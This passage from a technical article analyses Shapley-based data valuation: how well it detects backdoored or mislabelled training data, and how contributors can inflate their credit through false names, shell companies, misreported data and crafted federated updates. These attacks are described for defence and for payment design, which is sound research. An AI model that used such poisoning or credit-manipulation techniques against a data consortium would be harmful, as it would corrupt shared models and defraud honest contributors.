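| 0.1625 | 23 | 0 | 23 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 23 | −27 | −4 | 30 |

At $\lambda=0.1$ the buyer would be better off without P's data, yet P still earns 5 points because the Shapley value also counts the 20 points that P's data would add to an empty pool. It credited contributor F in much the same way, even though F's data made the deployed model worse. To decide whether to use P's data at all, the consortium should compare the last two columns.

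In this example, $\lambda$ is also the share of validation inputs that would have to carry the trigger to produce the same values. P's value would fall to zero when about one input in six carried it. In ordinary use, a trigger might appear in one input in a thousand, or not at all until the attacker uses it. At one in a thousand, P's value would still be 12.92 points. Adding triggered cases at their natural frequency therefore barely lowers P's value, so the consortium has to set $\lambda$ by how much damage the backdoor could do.

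A harm utility can also attribute harm to the wrong contributor. If P holds too few records to implant the backdoor alone, and the model learns it only when H's data is also present, the loss of 80 points appears only when both take part. The Shapley value then assigns 40 points of the loss to each. At $\lambda=0.1$, H would receive 19 points instead of 23 because of P's backdoor. The formula can't distinguish the contributor whose data carries the backdoor from the one whose data makes the model good enough to learn it. To tell them apart, the consortium needs to trace the poisoned records to their source.

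Shapley values have an advantage over leave-one-out when two poisoners hold the same poisoned data. Leave-one-out gives both poisoners a value of zero, as it does for any duplicates, while the Shapley value gives each a penalty of 40.

### Wrong labels and low values

Mislabelled data is easier to catch than a backdoor because it damages ordinary predictions. The three data sets in which Ghorbani and Zou found low values for mislabelled examples were:

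- 3,000 emails for a spam filter, 600 of them with flipped labels;
- 1,000 photographs of flowers, 100 of them mislabelled;
- 1,000 pictures of clothing, 100 of them mislabelled.

They used a different model for each of the three datasets and inspected the training examples from the lowest value upwards. Leave-one-out values found the mislabelled examples reasonably well in the flower dataset, where the model was a logistic regression, but did only about as well as random inspection in the other two.

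The low Shapley values are good evidence that mislabelled examples receive less credit when validation accuracy is the utility. However, the test measures how the values rank, not whether they are positive or negative. A mislabelled example can rank among the lowest and still have a positive value, so a consortium that pays for every positive value would pay for it.

Honest data can also have a negative value. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value. They suspect that Nottingham had an unusual mix of patients, because age was the strongest predictor of the disease overall, but the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients there did not differ significantly. In another experiment, they valued training photographs for a model that classifies faces as male or female. They tested the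 model on a balanced set of faces. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man, and men made up 79% of the training data. A low value is therefore a reason to inspect data, but it isn't enough to accuse someone of poisoning it.

### Zero as a threshold

In *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked whether a value of zero separates helpful examples from harmful ones. They computed KNN-Shapley values for 10,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative in tone, sorted the sentences by value and cut the list into 20 equal groups. Then they removed one group at a time and counted a group as harmful if removing it raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

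Only 1,452 sentences had negative values, but another 4,548 had positive values and still fell in the harmful region. Removing the first set raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%, and removing the second as well raised it to 89.8%. Together, these sentences made the classifier less accurate, though they were ordinary data that nobody had poisoned. Some may have been harmless individually, since the test measured the effect of removing whole groups.

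Across nine data sets, between 33% and 81% of the harmful region had positive values, with an average of 56%. These percentages depend on how many groups the list is divided into. For the labelled sentences, the counts above give 76% with 20 groups, while the paper's figure is 56% with 100 groups.

Yang and colleagues attribute the positive values of harmful samples to small coalitions. Their utility is the share of the $K$ nearest neighbours that have the right label, and a missing neighbour counts the same as a wrong one. In a coalition of fewer than $K$ examples, an added example fills an empty place, so it can raise the utility but never lower it. The training example farthest from a validation case therefore gets a value of $1/N$ if its label matches, although in a training set of realistic size it would never be among the $K$ nearest neighbours.

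Their calibrated version gives zero to the $T$ farthest examples and starts the usual calculation from the next farthest. They set $T=N-2K$ and $K=10$, so only the 20 nearest examples share the credit for each validation case. They describe this as excluding coalitions smaller than $T$, but the printed formula applies ordinary KNN-Shapley to the $2K$ nearest examples, which gives different numbers.

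The earlier case of the diseased patient, with $K=1$, shows the effect. W and Y have the right label, X and Z have the wrong one, and W is nearest.

| | W | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Calibrated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Calibration removes the credit that Y earned only from coalitions with neither W nor X. It also removes X's penalty, which is a drawback. The total credit stays the same, so calibration only moves it between examples. When contributors share a fixed sum, inflated values therefore reduce the payments to people whose data the classifier uses.

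Calibration cut the average share of the harmful region with positive values from 56% to 10%. Average accuracy was 82.9% with all the data, 86.5% after removing everything with a negative KNN-Shapley value, and 89.6% after doing the same with calibrated values. In a test on photographs with 30% of the labels flipped, most mislabelled photographs had negative calibrated values, but a small portion had slightly positive ones. The calibrated threshold still concerns only clean accuracy, so it wouldn't expose P.

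### Backdoors in federated training

The coordinator of federated training can't inspect anyone's records. Wang and colleagues tested whether their federated Shapley value could still be used to find compromised participants. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. An attacker controlled 30% of the participants and mixed backdoored images with clean ones in their training. The coordinator then checked participants from the lowest value upwards.

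Shapley values were more effective than leave-one-out values for identifying the compromised participants. Wang and colleagues looked for low contributions to the main task, so they could detect the backdoor only indirectly. Nearly a third of the images in each compromised training batch carried the backdoor, which probably made those participants less useful for ordinary predictions. An attacker who poisoned less of the data might have escaped detection.

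Detection was harder when participants held different kinds of data. In that version of the digits test, Wang and colleagues sorted the images by digit before dividing them up, so most participants had images of only a few digits. Some honest participants then contributed little to the main task and looked much like the compromised ones. In a separate test with 20 participants whose labels were partly wrong, leave-one-out did about as well as the Shapley value when everyone's data was alike, but worse when it differed.

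Detection was difficult partly because participants collect extra credit in the early rounds. Dividing each round's values by their overall size before adding up the rounds improved detection a lot. But the normalised values no longer add up to the model's total gain and are no longer linear in the utility. A coordinator could use them to decide whom to investigate and keep the original values for payment.

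Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, propose a much faster method, which they call hierarchical gradient-based Shapley. It groups participants whose updates point in similar directions, estimates a Shapley value for each group from the fall in validation loss, and divides that value among the members. Participant $i$'s share depends on

$$s_i = g_i\cdot g_{\text{val}}$$

the dot product of the participant's gradient with the gradient on a trusted validation set. A gate gives nothing to anyone whose score is zero or negative. The other members divide the group's value in proportion to an exponential function of their scores.

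The "heroes" are participants with unusual but valuable data, such as a hospital with many rare cases. Krum tends to misclassify them as attackers because their updates are far from everyone else's. Cheng and colleagues also compared their method with Fed-Influence, which estimates how much each participant affects the model, and GTG-Shapley, an earlier approximation of the Shapley value. Attackers made up 30% of the participants. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random attacker below a random honest participant, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

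| Attack | Krum | Fed-Influence | GTG-Shapley | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped diagnoses, chest X-rays | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Corrupted text, programming questions | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Backdoor, handwriting | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The last two rows cover different attacks on different kinds of data, yet each Shapley method has the same detection score in both rows, and its other detection figures match too. That would be quite a coincidence, so one row may be a copying error.

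The backdoor row also omits how often the trigger still worked, which is the most important number. The paper gives only ordinary accuracy, which fell from 84.5% to 83.2% with no defence. It marks Fed-Influence as a failure at 83.9% and GTG-Shapley as a success at 84.1%, but a 0.2-point difference on ordinary inputs can't establish that one failed and the other worked. If anything, these figures support the worry about backdoors, because an undefended attack took only 1.3 points off the accuracy that a consortium would normally pay for.

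The new method seems to rely heavily on its gate to find attackers. On the X-rays, removing the gate reduced the detection score from 0.99 to 0.50. But Shapley values can find attackers without a gate. In the paper's main comparison, ungated Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders scored between 0.98 and 0.99, although on the X-rays they took over five hours to compute, compared with 14 seconds for the new method. The gate may be making up for a weakness of the faster approximation.

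Like clean accuracy, the score $s_i$ measures only the part of an update that affects the validation loss. Two kinds of attacker who knew the rule and targeted the score lowered detection on the X-rays to 0.94 and 0.92. Each attacker of the harder-to-detect kind received about 0.2% of the budget, or about 6% in total for 30 attackers among 100 hospitals.

The method is also less accurate when participants' data is too similar, the opposite of the problem Wang and colleagues encountered. When every participant held random draws from the same data, the groups became arbitrary, and the method's rank correlation with the reference Shapley values fell to 0.45, from about 0.96 in the normal setting.

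### Comparing samples with clean data

Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, look for bad data without measuring any model's accuracy. They compare the training set as a whole with a clean validation set. The distance between two examples has one part for how different the images are and another for how different their classes are. An algorithm then finds the cheapest way to match the whole training set to the validation set. If $f_i$ is the cost that this matching assigns to training example $i$, the example's value is

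$$-\Big(f_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} f_j\Big)$$

An example that is harder to match than the average has a negative value. These values always add up to zero, so a negative value means only that an example is worse than average. For the same reason, the values can't be used to divide a payment, but they are useful for deciding which examples to inspect.

In the main backdoor test, Just and colleagues added a trigger to 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them as aeroplanes. The 20% of images with the lowest LAVA values included at least 80% of the poisoned ones. Removing images in order of LAVA value, lowest first, weakened the backdoor early on, while the other methods had an effect only after more than 13,000 removals. However, at 80% detection, about four of every five images removed using LAVA are clean.

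KNN-Shapley was the only Shapley method in these tests, because the versions that require retraining would have taken too long on 50,000 images. It did better on a set of traffic signs, where 1,764 of 35,888 images carried a backdoor. All the poisoned images were among the roughly 11,000 that KNN-Shapley valued lowest, and among the 5,000 that LAVA valued lowest. KNN-Shapley used a clean validation set, which had no images with the trigger. It probably found the poisoned signs because the attacker had changed their labels, so they were partly ordinary mislabelled images.

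In a subtler attack that left the labels unchanged, Just and colleagues blended a picture of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs so that the model would mistake that one cat for a frog. LAVA had to remove 11,000 images to catch 40 of the 50 poisoned ones, or 275 removals for each one caught. That was still about 60% fewer removals than the best alternative needed. If a contributor supplied ten thousand good photographs and a handful of bad ones, their total value would reveal almost nothing about the bad ones.

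LAVA depends on bad data looking different from clean data. When Just and colleagues hid pictures of deer among pictures of trucks, 94% of the first 500 images LAVA flagged were deer, but when they hid cats among dogs, only 46% were cats. They also warn that the method may be vulnerable to poisoned data designed to resemble clean data.

### Checks before payment

A consortium can begin by computing values separately for each subgroup of patients. If a rare disease makes up 2% of the validation cases, data that lowers accuracy on that disease by 30 points lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, which a small gain on other cases would hide. A validation set of 400 cases would contain only eight with the disease, though, so the consortium needs to collect more of them. Subgroup values can't reveal harm to groups that nobody has recorded, such as patients scanned on a particular machine.

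Tests for known triggers can use the harm utility described above. Security specialists can supply a range of triggers. Before the consortium knows whose data is responsible, it can weight each trigger according to the possible damage. A clean result doesn't rule out triggers that weren't tested.

To find a better threshold than zero, the consortium can remove data in groups from the lowest value upwards, retrain, and see where accuracy stops improving. It should measure accuracy on cases it did not use to compute the values, since otherwise it may fit the threshold to noise in the validation set. It should inspect everything below the threshold, keeping the Nottingham example in mind. This check can't find data that improves ordinary accuracy but hides a backdoor.

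Adding up the evidence for each contributor also makes sense. Zahn and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with ten contributors and 40% of the data corrupted. When the wrong labels were easy to spot, weighting individual samples improved the model by 58%, and weighting whole contributors improved it by 74%. When the wrong labels looked like honest mistakes, the improvements were 17% and 88%. A contributor whose labels are consistently a little worse stands out in the total even if no single label does. Adding up works less well against someone who hides a few poisoned samples among many good ones.

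Reviewers should also inspect high-valued data, especially when it is unlike everyone else's. P earned 13 of the 36 points for clean accuracy, so someone who inspected only the lowest-valued data would probably never reach P. The risk is greater under a rule that heavily rewards unusual contributors. With the settings that Cheng and colleagues use, a moderate lead in the score gives a participant 148 times the share of an average member of the same group. An expert can check whether such a participant really has rare cases, but may see nothing wrong with pictures altered as subtly as the frogs.

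None of these checks will reliably find a trigger that nobody thought to test. P's harm value is −80 for the real trigger, but it could be 0 for every other one, the same as H's. If somebody discovers the trigger later, the consortium can correct the credit as long as it has kept the models trained on each coalition. It can score those models on the new trigger, compute the harm values and add them to the old values without retraining.

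## Guarding against contributors who inflate their values

The poisoner P damaged the model, but contributors who only want more money can take credit from others without making the model worse. They can register under several names, misreport their data during valuation, or shape the data and model updates they submit. A dishonest valuator can get a similar result by picking a favourable utility function, but contributors usually don't control that choice.

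### Copies under a second name

In the example where A and B hold identical data worth 20 points and C's different data adds 10, each contributor receives 10. If A registers a duplicate under a second name, three identical holders share the 20 points. A's total rises from 10 to 13.3 and B's falls to 6.7, although the model is the same. This happens because the formula treats every name as a separate player. In each ordering of the players, the 20 points go to whichever identical holder comes first, and two names give A two chances in three of being first.

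C would gain nothing from copying, because nobody else's data overlaps with C's and the two copies would earn 5 points each. Copying complementary data even reduces the owner's credit. Suppose scans and diagnoses are worthless apart, and the owner of the scans registers a copy. That owner's total share falls from a half to a third, because either copy can now replace the other. Copying therefore mainly threatens contributors whose data resembles someone else's, which probably includes most hospitals.

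*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) described the problem a year before Data Shapley appeared, and argued that Shapley's notion of fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can copy freely. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested the problem with a model that had to tell apart the digits 0, 2 and 8. One party held images of 0 and 8, and the other held images of 2 and 8. With accuracy as the utility, when one party copied its data, its total Shapley value rose as it added copies, up to four, and the honest party's value fell. The paper's defence keeps the Shapley formula but replaces accuracy with another utility, under which the two parties' values stayed equal.

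Another option is to change the weights. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proposes a Robust Shapley value that shrinks the ordinary weights until copying no longer pays. It keeps symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom but gives up efficiency, so it may pay out less than the total. The Banzhaf value also resists copying, and the three-contributor example shows the catch:

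| Names A uses | Shapley: A, B, C | Banzhaf: A, B, C | Banzhaf scaled up to 30: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| 2 | 13.3, 6.7, 10 | 10, 5, 10 | 12, 6, 12 |
| 3 | 15, 5, 10 | 7.5, 2.5, 10 | 11.3, 3.8, 15 |

With unscaled Banzhaf values, A gains nothing from using a second name and loses from using a third. But B still loses half its credit, and 5 of the 30 points are left unassigned. If the consortium scales the values up to distribute a fixed total, A again gains from the second name.

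### Shell companies

A contributor can also split data among several names without copying any of it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*.

Suppose A holds two records and B holds one, all of the same kind. One record brings 8 points of accuracy, two bring 12 and three bring 14. As a single player, A adds 12 points when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 9 and B's is 5. If A registers its two records under separate names, there are three players who share the 14 points equally. A's total rises to 9.33 and B's falls to 4.67.

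Let $g_s$ be the expected gain from adding one more record to $s$ records from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average if, for every $s$,

$$g_s-g_{s+1}>g_{s+1}-g_{s+2}$$

On a typical learning curve, each record adds less than the one before, and the gains fall more slowly as records are added. The condition describes this slowing. In the example, the gains are 8, 4 and 2 points, so they fall by 4 and then by 2. If they were 8, 5 and 2, they would fall by 3 each time, and splitting would change nothing.

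The proposed defence, Faithful Group Shapley, computes a Shapley value for every record and adds up the values of each contributor's records:

$$\mathrm{FGSV}(S_0)=\sum_{i\in S_0}\phi_i$$

A then receives 9.33 whether it uses one name or two. The rule removes the reason to split by crediting everyone as if they had already split completely, so B receives 4.67 instead of 5 when A is honest.

Lee and colleagues show that this sum is the only rule that satisfies their five axioms. They keep efficiency and linearity, and add faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how other people divide their data into groups. But they weaken symmetry and the null player axiom, which now apply to a group only if the required condition holds for its individual records. A hospital whose whole data set never changes the utility could therefore receive credit if some of its records would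 have mattered separately.

Estimating every record's value separately to get the sum would take a lot of computing. For a group that makes up a fixed share of $n$ records, the number of utility evaluations needed to reach a given accuracy grows roughly with $n^2$. Lee and colleagues' algorithm estimates the sum directly, and the number it needs grows roughly with $n$, provided that single records have little effect on models trained on a lot of data. Valuing records instead of hospitals also brings in many coalitions too small to train a sensible model on, and Diehl and Wilson showed how much the treatment of those coalitions can change payments.

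Faithful Group Shapley assumes a fixed set of records, so it doesn't stop contributors from copying records. It makes copying easier, because a contributor no longer needs a false name to gain from it. When each contributor is a single player, A gains nothing by submitting the same record twice under its own name, but when every record is a player, the extra record raises A's total to 13.3.

### Valuing clusters of evidence instead of names

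In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove that no rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable in all cases. A two-contributor example is enough to show this. If A's and B's data are useful only together, each receives half the credit. If A splits its data between two names and the model needs all three parts, each name receives a third, so A's share rises to two thirds. With $k$ names, A's share is $k/(k+1)$.

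A registration fee limits this kind of splitting. If the two contributors share \$900, A gains \$150 from a second name and \$75 from a third, so a fee of \$100 per extra name would stop A at two names. A fee of \$150 would remove the profit, but it might also keep out small honest contributors.

Burnat and Davidson's main defence changes who the players are. The valuator links records that appear to be copies or close variants, using file fingerprints, similarity scores or records of where the data came from. Each connected cluster becomes one player. Before training, a standard representative replaces the cluster's contents, so ten copies of an image don't count ten times. The payment to name $i$ is then

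$$p_i=\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\phi_k$$

where $\phi_k$ is the Shapley value of cluster $k$, or another semivalue, and $a_{i,k}$ is the share of that cluster assigned to $i$.

An owner gains nothing from using false names if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and the owner's combined share of each cluster does not depend on how many names the owner uses. Burnat and Davidson also bound the gain when the evidence is imperfect. The bound depends on how much share the extra names receive, how much value moves into new clusters, how far the original clusters' values shift, and the error in estimating them.

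The method was tested on synthetic data with eight providers, each holding 60 examples. The figures show the cheating provider's total payment as a multiple of what it would have received if it had been honest.

| Manipulation | Shapley value for each name | Clusters from source records | Clusters with true owners known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
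| Near copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The clusters work well against copies but do nothing when a contributor simply splits a data set, because the parts resemble each other no more than they resemble anyone else's data. Only evidence about the owners, such as linked accounts, licences or identity checks, helps against splitting.

Linking too many records is worse than linking none. With a loose similarity threshold, the method sometimes merged honest providers' data, and a cheater who simply split their data received 1.84 times the honest payment, compared with 1.60 times without the defence. The right threshold also depends on the data. For photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near copies. For news texts, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 and above the cheater received about 1.78 times the honest payment. Burnat and Davidson predicted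 a safe range for another set of photographs before running the attack, and the defence worked at the thresholds they tested from 0.80 up. This result is encouraging, but the attack used the kind of variation that the prediction assumed.

Clustering doesn't solve the original example with A and B either. A's two entries and B's entry are identical, so they form one cluster worth 20 points. If the three names split those points equally, A receives 13.3 again. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether B is an independent hospital or another of A's names. Burnat and Davidson's method gives up exact Shapley fairness between the submitted names, and in cases like this it also needs reliable evidence of ownership.

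A valuator can combine clustering with Faithful Group Shapley by first removing copies, then computing a Shapley value for each remaining cluster and adding up the values for each owner. This handles both copies and regrouping, as long as no cluster contains more than one owner's data.

### Misreporting data while someone computes the values

Hospitals that can't pool their records have to take part in the retraining themselves. The deployed model is already finished by then, so a participant can misreport its data in the extra training runs without making that model worse. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how much a participant can gain by doing this in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*.

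How a participant can inflate its value depends on the weight each coalition's score has in its total, as does the dishonest valuator's search for a favourable utility. Suppose the participants' data comes in blocks, and each participant's value is the sum of its blocks' Shapley values. A higher score for a coalition then raises a participant's value if the participant supplies a larger share of that coalition's blocks than of all the blocks, and lowers it if the share is smaller. A participant with 4 of the 12 blocks benefits when coalitions that get over a third of their blocks from it score well, and when coalitions that get under a third from it score badly. It can influence both kinds of score because it takes part in the training.

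In experiments with three participants, one misreported its data in each of 90 runs. Its Shapley value rose by 139% on apartment data, 106% on bank marketing data and 210% on health data. Since Shapley values add up to a fixed total, the other two together lost the amount it gained. Its leave-one-out value rose by as much as 53,000%, mostly because it started close to zero. Its Banzhaf value rose by 81% to 348%.

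The paper's remedy, Truth-Shapley, first computes a Shapley value for each participant, treating the participant's complete data set as one player. A second Shapley calculation then divides that value among the participant's blocks of data. The participant's overall value depends only on runs that use complete data sets, so the participant can no longer gain by making a run with part of its data look bad. A better score in the runs that still count never lowers that value.

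Truth-Shapley satisfies efficiency and linearity, but it satisfies symmetry only within each participant's data, so two equally useful blocks from different participants may receive different amounts of credit. The axiom for blocks that always add the same amount also holds only within each participant's data.

The guarantee holds only if each participant expects its real data set to produce the best model of any data it could supply. A hospital that held back good records during the original training and used them in the valuation runs would break that assumption. The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in the experiments, but this follows almost directly from the definition, because the attack changed nothing in the runs that called for the participant's full data set.

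Truth-Shapley and Faithful Group Shapley have opposite weaknesses. The Shapley values that rose by 106% to 210% were sums over blocks, and Faithful Group Shapley also calculates credit this way. Truth-Shapley treats each contributor as one player, which shell companies exploit. If contributors hand their records to a trusted party for training, they can't misreport them later, and adding up the records' values is better. If the records stay with the hospitals but everyone knows who the hospitals are, Truth-Shapley makes more sense.

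Other work tries to reward honest submission in Bayesian learning, where a model updates probabilities as data arrives. In one test with 20 sources, *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) found that a source received its highest average Shapley value when it was truthful, but one of the five alternative strategies came within 0.2% of that value.

### Updates that don't reflect the participant's data

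Federated training is also open to manipulation, because the coordinator sees only the participants' updates. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, showed that a participant with poor data can earn a high score by sending updates that imitate the shared model's progress. They report that this worked against all five scoring methods they tested, including the federated Shapley value and leave-one-out. In one case, which used a score based on the accuracy of each participant's own model rather than a Shapley value, the lowest-ranked of ten participants rose to second place.

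The final model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the best result, so checking accuracy would not reveal the problem. Six countermeasures were also inadequate. Under the federated Shapley value, imitating an update took 31 times less computation than honest training on handwritten digits, and 271 times less on small photographs. A participant could therefore skip most of the computation and still be paid for its supposed contribution. Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers only scores based on the similarity between updates, so the evidence about Shapley values comes only from the experiments.

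In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) attacked leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley, which approximates the Shapley value. With five participants and census data, the attacker's GTG-Shapley score rose by 236% on average when the participants' data was similar and by 39% when it differed. The attacker knew the whole validation set and saw the other participants' updates first. Both are strong assumptions, and a coordinator can make the first harder to meet by keeping the validation cases secret.

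The manipulated updates often improved the shared model, and Pejo and colleagues argue that these updates deserve the higher score. I think that is right only if the consortium pays for updates. If it pays for data, the extra credit goes to someone who contributed no extra data. An update fitted to the validation cases may also help less with new patients.

An attacker could also lower a rival's score using only 1% to 3% of the validation set. But the attacker's own score fell by more than the rival's, and repeated attacks damaged the model enough for the coordinator to notice.

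Some scores were so noisy that a participant with bad data could get nearly as much credit as one with good data, without manipulating anything. In a test without attackers, one participant had correct labels and another had entirely random ones. With ordinary averaging of the updates, GTG-Shapley gave the first 20% of the credit and the second 19%. A consortium should run a test like this before worrying about subtler attacks.

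### Attacks on other attribution scores

Several studies often cited as evidence against data valuation attacked methods other than Shapley values. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions and TRAK, which use gradients to estimate how training examples affect a model's outputs. Their scheme paid contributors only for the 100 most influential training examples for each test case. Barely visible changes to images and altered wording in texts raised the attacker's share of the payments to between 1.9 and 6.4 times its original size. In the strongest case, an attacker who supplied about 1% of the images received 6.3% of the money. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

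*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) studies a score that compares how often a model labels a training example correctly when trained with and without it. This is a leave-one-out value with the example itself as the only test case, so it gives high scores to unusual data whether or not that data improves predictions on other examples. Altering ten images raised their average score by 0.62 for handwritten digits and 0.43 for small photographs, on a scale with a maximum of 1. With 1,000 altered images, the gains shrank to 0.20 and 0.09. The altered images looked unnatural, so a reviewer might well have noticed them, but the model's test accuracy did not fall significantly.

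Whoever computes the scores can manipulate them without changing the data or the metric. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, trained altered models that lost at most 3% in accuracy but gave a chosen example the highest influence score. This worked for 64% to 88% of the examples they tried, depending on the data set. They also proved that some examples' scores can't be manipulated this way, whatever the model.

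These percentages don't carry over to Data Shapley, which averages over many retrained models and scores them on separate cases. In-Run Data Shapley is closer to the methods that Wang and colleagues attacked. Its first-order version values data by a dot product of gradients, and one of their attacks worked by raising the same product on imitation models. They didn't test In-Run Data Shapley, but a consortium that plans to base payments on it should first make small, deliberate changes to its own data and see how much the payments change.

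## Turning values into credit and payment

Even if nobody has manipulated the values, they are measured in points of accuracy or units of error, and contributors want dollars. The consortium still has to decide how much money to divide, how many dollars a point of accuracy is worth, and how to treat negative values.

### How much money the values divide

In the example where A and B hold identical data and C holds something different, each of the three has a Shapley value of 10 points. If the model earns \$900 and all of it goes to the contributors, each gets \$300.

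Suppose the developer who wrote the training code and paid for the computers joins as a fourth player, without whom no coalition can produce a model. The Shapley value then gives the developer \$550, C \$150, and A and B \$100 each. C now gets more than A because C's data adds 10 points whenever the developer comes before C, which happens in half of all orders. A's data adds its 20 points only when the developer comes before A and B comes after A, which happens in a sixth of them. Most consortia would probably negotiate the developer's share separately, but the choice of whether to count the developer as a player can also change how the contributors' shares compare with each other.

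The Shapley values also divide only the gain over a model without the contributors' data. If customers would pay \$900 for the model trained on that data and \$400 for a public model that anyone can download, the contributors' data accounts for the \$500 difference.

If revenue rises in proportion to accuracy, payments are the same whether points are converted to dollars before or after the Shapley calculation, because Shapley values are linear. Otherwise, the conversion has to come first. Suppose a hospital pays \$900 for the full 30 points and nothing for less. C's data is now essential, while A and B can replace each other, so C gets \$600 and A and B get \$150 each. Calculating the values in points and then multiplying by \$30 would have given each of the three \$300.

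### Who pays for negative values

Suppose three other contributors have values of 12, 8 and −5, which add up to 15 points, and the buyer pays \$60 a point.

| Treatment of the negative value | Value 12 | Value 8 | Value −5 | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the contributor | \$720 | \$480 | −\$300 | \$900 |
| Divide \$900 among the positive values | \$540 | \$360 | \$0 | \$900 |
| Pay the positive values in full | \$720 | \$480 | \$0 | \$1,200 |

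The obvious choice for a consortium with a fixed sum is to divide it among the positive values, which gives payments of 9, 6 and 0 points. The harmful contributor pays nothing, and the other two lose a quarter of their credit because of someone else's data. Paying the positive values in full avoids that loss, but the buyer then pays for 20 points and gets 15.

Charging contributors for harm is reasonable if they were careless or dishonest, but much harder to justify if they were honest and had unusual data, like the Nottingham health centre whose patient records had a negative value. Few hospitals would join a project that might charge them. A refundable deposit would limit the risk, especially if the contributor loses it only when an inspection finds a fault they could have avoided.

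Replacing negative values with zero also rewards noise. If a contributor's data is worth nothing but the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the contributor receives 0.8 points on average, or \$48 under the third treatment. Replacing negative values also gives people a reason to register good and bad data under separate names. If its batches don't interact, a hospital with one batch worth 10 points and another worth −5 would receive 5 points under one name and 10 under two.

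It is often better to remove data with a negative leave-one-out value and retrain before paying anyone.

### What each rule rewards

How the consortium treats duplicates depends on what it thinks people deserve credit for. The table uses A, B and C again, with A joining first.

| Rule | A | B | C | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10 | 10 | 10 | What a contributor adds on average over all possible orders |
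| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 | What the model would lose if the contributor left now |
| First-come credit | 20 | 0 | 10 | What the contributor added on arrival |

The Shapley value doesn't depend on how contributors got their data or who joined first. If contributors A and B have the same data, either could have supplied it, so they share the credit. This seems right if they collected it independently and neither had any say in who joined first.

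Under first-come credit, the order in which people actually contributed matters morally. This suits a case where contributor B copied contributor A, but seems harsh if B did the same work independently a week later.

Leave-one-out rewards contributors whose data the others' data can't replace. Its values are closest to what each contributor could demand by threatening to leave on their own, although A and B could demand 20 points by threatening to leave together. Scaling the leave-one-out values up to pay out \$900 would give all the money to C.

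### Equal, earliest and marginal credit for news

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) compares similar rules on a real collection of news articles. It covers payment for articles that an AI system retrieves to answer a question, not articles it trains on, but the problem of dividing credit is much the same.

Their system uses a language model to break articles into single facts and comments, and merges those that mean the same thing. For each one it records every publisher that carried it and when. When an answer cites a fact, one of three rules divides the credit:

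- Equal credit splits it among all publishers that carried the fact.
- Earliest credit gives it all to whoever published the fact first.
- Marginal credit treats an incomplete answer as worthless and pays publishers for completing it, averaged over random orders.

Suppose an answer cites two facts. Publishers A and B both carried one fact, with A publishing it first, and only publisher C carried the other. Equal credit gives A 25%, B 25% and C 50%. Earliest credit gives A 50%, B 0% and C 50%. Marginal credit gives A 17%, B 17% and C 67%.

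All three results are Shapley values, but of different games. For equal credit, a coalition's utility is the share of the facts it can supply. For earliest credit, it is the share of the facts that its members published first. For marginal credit, it is 1 if the coalition can supply every fact and 0 otherwise. The fact that a payment is a Shapley value is therefore not a reason to prefer it to the other two.

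The game behind earliest credit assumes that B's copy is worth nothing even when A's article is unavailable, which Mobius and colleagues acknowledge is literally false. They get the same payments by keeping the utility for equal credit and using only the historical order instead of averaging over all orders. So the two ways of rewarding early contributors, putting dates into the utility or giving up symmetry, lead to the same result here.

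They tested the rules on 1,974 search queries about the conflict between Iran and the United States, all from one hour in June 2026. The articles came from 1,375 publishers. About a tenth were "premium", meaning established outlets with large newsgathering operations.

| | Equal | Earliest | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium publishers' share | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% | 49.6% |
| Share of the ten largest recipients | 23.2% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
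| Contributing publishers who get nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

Earliest and marginal credit give premium publishers about the same total but divide it differently among them. If a marketplace switched from one rule to the other, about a third of the money would go to different publishers. One premium outlet got 0.6% of the money under equal credit, 4.7% under earliest credit and 0.7% under marginal credit. Other publishers copied its facts widely, which dilutes its share when everyone who carried a fact gets paid.

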